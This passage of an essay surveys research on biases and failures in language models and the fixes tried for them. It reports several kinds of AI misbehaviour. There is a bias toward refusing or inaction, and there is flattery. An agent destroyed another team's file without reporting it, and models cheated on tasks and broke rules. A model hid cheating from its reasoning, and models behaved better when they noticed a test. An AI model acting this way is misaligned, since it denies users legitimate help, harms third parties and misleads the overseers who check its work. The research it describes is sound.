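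Kraishan found that framing moved answers in the opposite direction from the human bias in all seven models, including the reasoning models, by a third of the scale on average. Ge's gambles state probabilities and payoffs, so a model can calculate an answer regardless of the wording, which is harder in a business scenario. Kraishan suggests that training models to sound rational may have made them overcorrect. If so, a model would pass a test for human-like framing bias even though its answers still depend on the wording.

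### Omission bias

Omission bias is a preference for doing nothing, even when action and inaction lead to equivalent harm. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found a stronger omission bias in models than in people. They gave 13 moral dilemmas to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 Americans, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). Unlike people, the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was put. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A typical model says "no" both to leaving the call to help and to staying on it.

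Human text doesn't seem to be the source of this bias. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found both biases in the one trained to be a chatbot. Neither appeared in the version that had only learned to predict text, or in one that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. This is good evidence that chatbot training caused the biases in Llama, although it covers only one family of models.

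Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 218 pairs of dilemmas in *OMIT the Action*. In one pair, a friend either waits for permission to put down a badly injured deer or will do it unless told to stop. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first case and lets the friend kill it in the second, so its answers reflect a preference for inaction rather than a view about whether the deer should be killed.

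| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

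In each family, the larger model has less omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash has the least, but it often errs in the other direction. The rates are high partly because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which moral theories disagree. On average, models chose inaction both times in about 30% of these pairs, compared with 17% in a random sample of all usable pairs.

### Overconfidence and invented facts

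Trent Cash and colleagues (2025) asked people and chatbots to identify 20 drawings and to estimate their scores before and after. Google's Gemini predicted about 10 correct answers, got fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated 14. ChatGPT identified about as many drawings as people did. Both people and chatbots tended to be overconfident beforehand, but people were better at adjusting their estimates after the task. These models are old, and Gemini's result reflects its poor image recognition in 2025 as much as its overconfidence.

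An overconfident model may invent facts, which researchers call hallucination. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* defines it as fluent text that departs from the source material or the truth. People also fill gaps in memory with things that never happened, but they rarely invent a court case and its reference number.

Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025), mostly at OpenAI, blame part of the problem on how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing. They propose telling models to answer only if they are more than, say, 75% sure, and deducting three points for each mistake. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects this score from answering:

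*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

The score is positive only if *p* is above 0.75, so guessing with less confidence than that no longer helps. OpenAI illustrated the difference with two of its models on a test of obscure facts. The older o4-mini almost always answered, and got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong. A small version of GPT-5 declined to answer about half the questions, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The usual scoring ranks o4-mini slightly higher, although it made almost three times as many errors.

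### Flattery and long documents

Models are also prone to sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants rated the flattering answers as better, which helps explain why training on approval produces them. The problem persists in newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, gives Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released in November 2026, a score of 17% for sycophancy.

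A language model can overlook facts in a long text even though, unlike a person who has read it and forgotten much of it, the model still has the whole text available. Ali Modarressi and colleagues (2025) hid single facts in long passages and asked questions that shared few words with them. For example, a passage might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would ask which character has been to Dresden. GPT-4o got 99% right with short passages but only 70% when they reached 32,000 tokens. The software company Chroma tested 18 models the same year and found that they became less reliable with longer inputs even at simple tasks, such as copying out a list of repeated words. A larger working memory, one of the advantages on Bostrom's list, therefore helps less than its size suggests unless the model can also find the relevant information in it.

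### Cheating on tasks

Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task properly. In one Gray Swan test, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

Gray Swan measured how often 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios and published the results in December 2026. The rate ranged from less than 1% of runs to more than 60%.

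| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Google made three of these models, with rates from 8% to 63%, so training a network on scores doesn't have to make it cheat often. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on them.

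Models that rarely misbehave on ordinary tasks may still do so on hard ones. Britain's AI Security Institute gave five leading models cybersecurity tests with explicit rules, and all five broke the rules, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked afterwards, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that the automated monitor used to detect cheating may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher.

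### Teams in which nobody checks

Sotala expected copies of a digital mind with a common goal to co-operate well. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, show how a team of identical models can still fail. They asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 would cost an average of $1,445.

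Programs written by one agent caught more cases than those written by a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. A model's general ability and its behaviour when working alone are therefore poor guides to how a team of its copies will behave.

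Each coder tended to stick to its own part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem if they found it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, 85% of people who thought they alone could hear someone having a seizure went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it too.

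The table gives the improvement over an ordinary team on the sepsis task, averaged across all the models. The last column gives the share of that improvement that statistically disappears once the analysis accounts for testing, discovering and fixing problems.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught | Share explained by checking and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24 points | 84% |
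| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 74% |
| Team with a written safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with one coder as safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with both document and lead | 32 points | 62% |

Giving the safety lead authority to change any part of the program restored the checking that teams had neglected. The document did little to improve checking but made the coders more cautious. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, and the group chat's benefit could have been due to chance.

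The remedy worked, but the task was designed so that catching more cases meant spending more on treatment. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and another Claude model judged from the transcripts whether agents had checked their work. Even so, the failure suggests that sharing a goal isn't enough for copies to co-operate well, and that someone also has to be responsible for the result.

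### Longer reasoning and better prompts

More reasoning improves models' performance in mathematics. Kraishan tested whether it also reduces bias in their judgements, by varying the limit on how many tokens they could use to reason. When Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that followed the limits most closely, went from no reasoning to an average of 620 tokens, its bias didn't reliably fall. Reasoning models were also no less biased than similar models that didn't reason. The study can't rule out a benefit from much longer reasoning, because no model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any scenario.

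Asking a model to restate every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios. But the reduction was less than a tenth of the anchor's original effect, and with so few scenarios it could have been chance.

Averaging several guesses makes people more accurate, so Jhang asked models for five estimates in a single reply. This cut Qwen3-8B's anchoring index from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised that of gpt-oss-120b from 0.04 to 0.20. The largest effect in the formal tests was an 11-percentage-point increase in error, which occurred when gpt-oss-120b had already been told that an event had happened and was asked for five estimates of its probability instead of one. Five numbers in one reply influence one another, so their errors don't cancel out as those of separate guesses do.

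Giving a model more information can help, but not reliably. Chandramouli and Gernand let models read up to four short notes about the options before choosing. GPT-4.1's framing gap shrank from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o mini's grew from 60 to 66. Most of the notes gave reasons to avoid the gamble, which may explain some of the improvement. Lee and colleagues reduced omission bias by prompting models to consider moral principles before answering, but some models then favoured action in both versions of a dilemma.

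### Search engines and proof checkers

Some of the largest improvements have come from giving models outside tools. OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-4o answered 38% of questions correctly on a test of obscure facts, and that a version with web search answered 90%. However, web pages can be wrong and can contain hidden instructions that hijack an agent.

A proof checker is stricter and would have rejected the Riemann hypothesis proof for a single false step, however confidently a model had written it. The model still makes mistakes, but the checker catches them. However, a checker can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended, and no comparable program exists for moral advice or business decisions.

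### Retraining

In 2025, OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research trained the model o3 to reason about rules against deception before acting. The share of test runs in which it secretly broke rules fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the retrained model also remarked more often that it might be taking a test, and the researchers found that this awareness accounted for some of the improvement, so its behaviour outside tests may have improved less.

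Punishing the visible signs of an error can hide the error without removing it. Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. When the penalty was strong, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

Retraining can also spread a fault from one task to others. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The retrained model gave harmful answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none.

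### Changing a model's internals

Changing the network directly is the closest match to Sotala's idea of rewriting a mental shortcut. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), in work with Anthropic, recorded the activity inside two small models when they flattered users and when they didn't. The average difference is a pattern associated with flattery, and subtracting it while a model runs makes the model flatter people less. The same method also made the models invent fewer facts. Strong corrections lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge. Applying the pattern during training, so that training pushed the model less toward the bad habit, lowered the scores less.

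Researchers have edited single facts in a model by changing a few of its parameters. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy, but Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) found that models often failed to update the facts that followed from an edit.

Sotala's case assumed that a digital mind could find the procedure behind an error and replace it. A trained network is more like a brain than an ordinary program in this respect, because no separate piece of code produces anchoring and its billions of parameters each contribute to many abilities. Changing them to fix one fault may damage something else or have unexpected effects.

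Engineers have a great advantage over anyone trying to correct a person, because they can question a changed copy of a system thousands of times and discard it if it gets worse. Jhang's study alone used more than 30,000 trials. The results in this section support Sotala's proposal to test changes on many copies much more strongly than they support his hope that a mind could simply rewrite its faults.

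Testing also requires a standard for the right answer. Dentella and colleagues argue that removing a bias is never neutral, because someone has to choose that standard. Programming a self-driving car never to swerve is a moral choice, as is programming it to swerve and hit one pedestrian instead of three. Their argument is strong for such dilemmas and also applies to biases that are useful in some settings, but it is weak for the disease test, where anyone can check the arithmetic.
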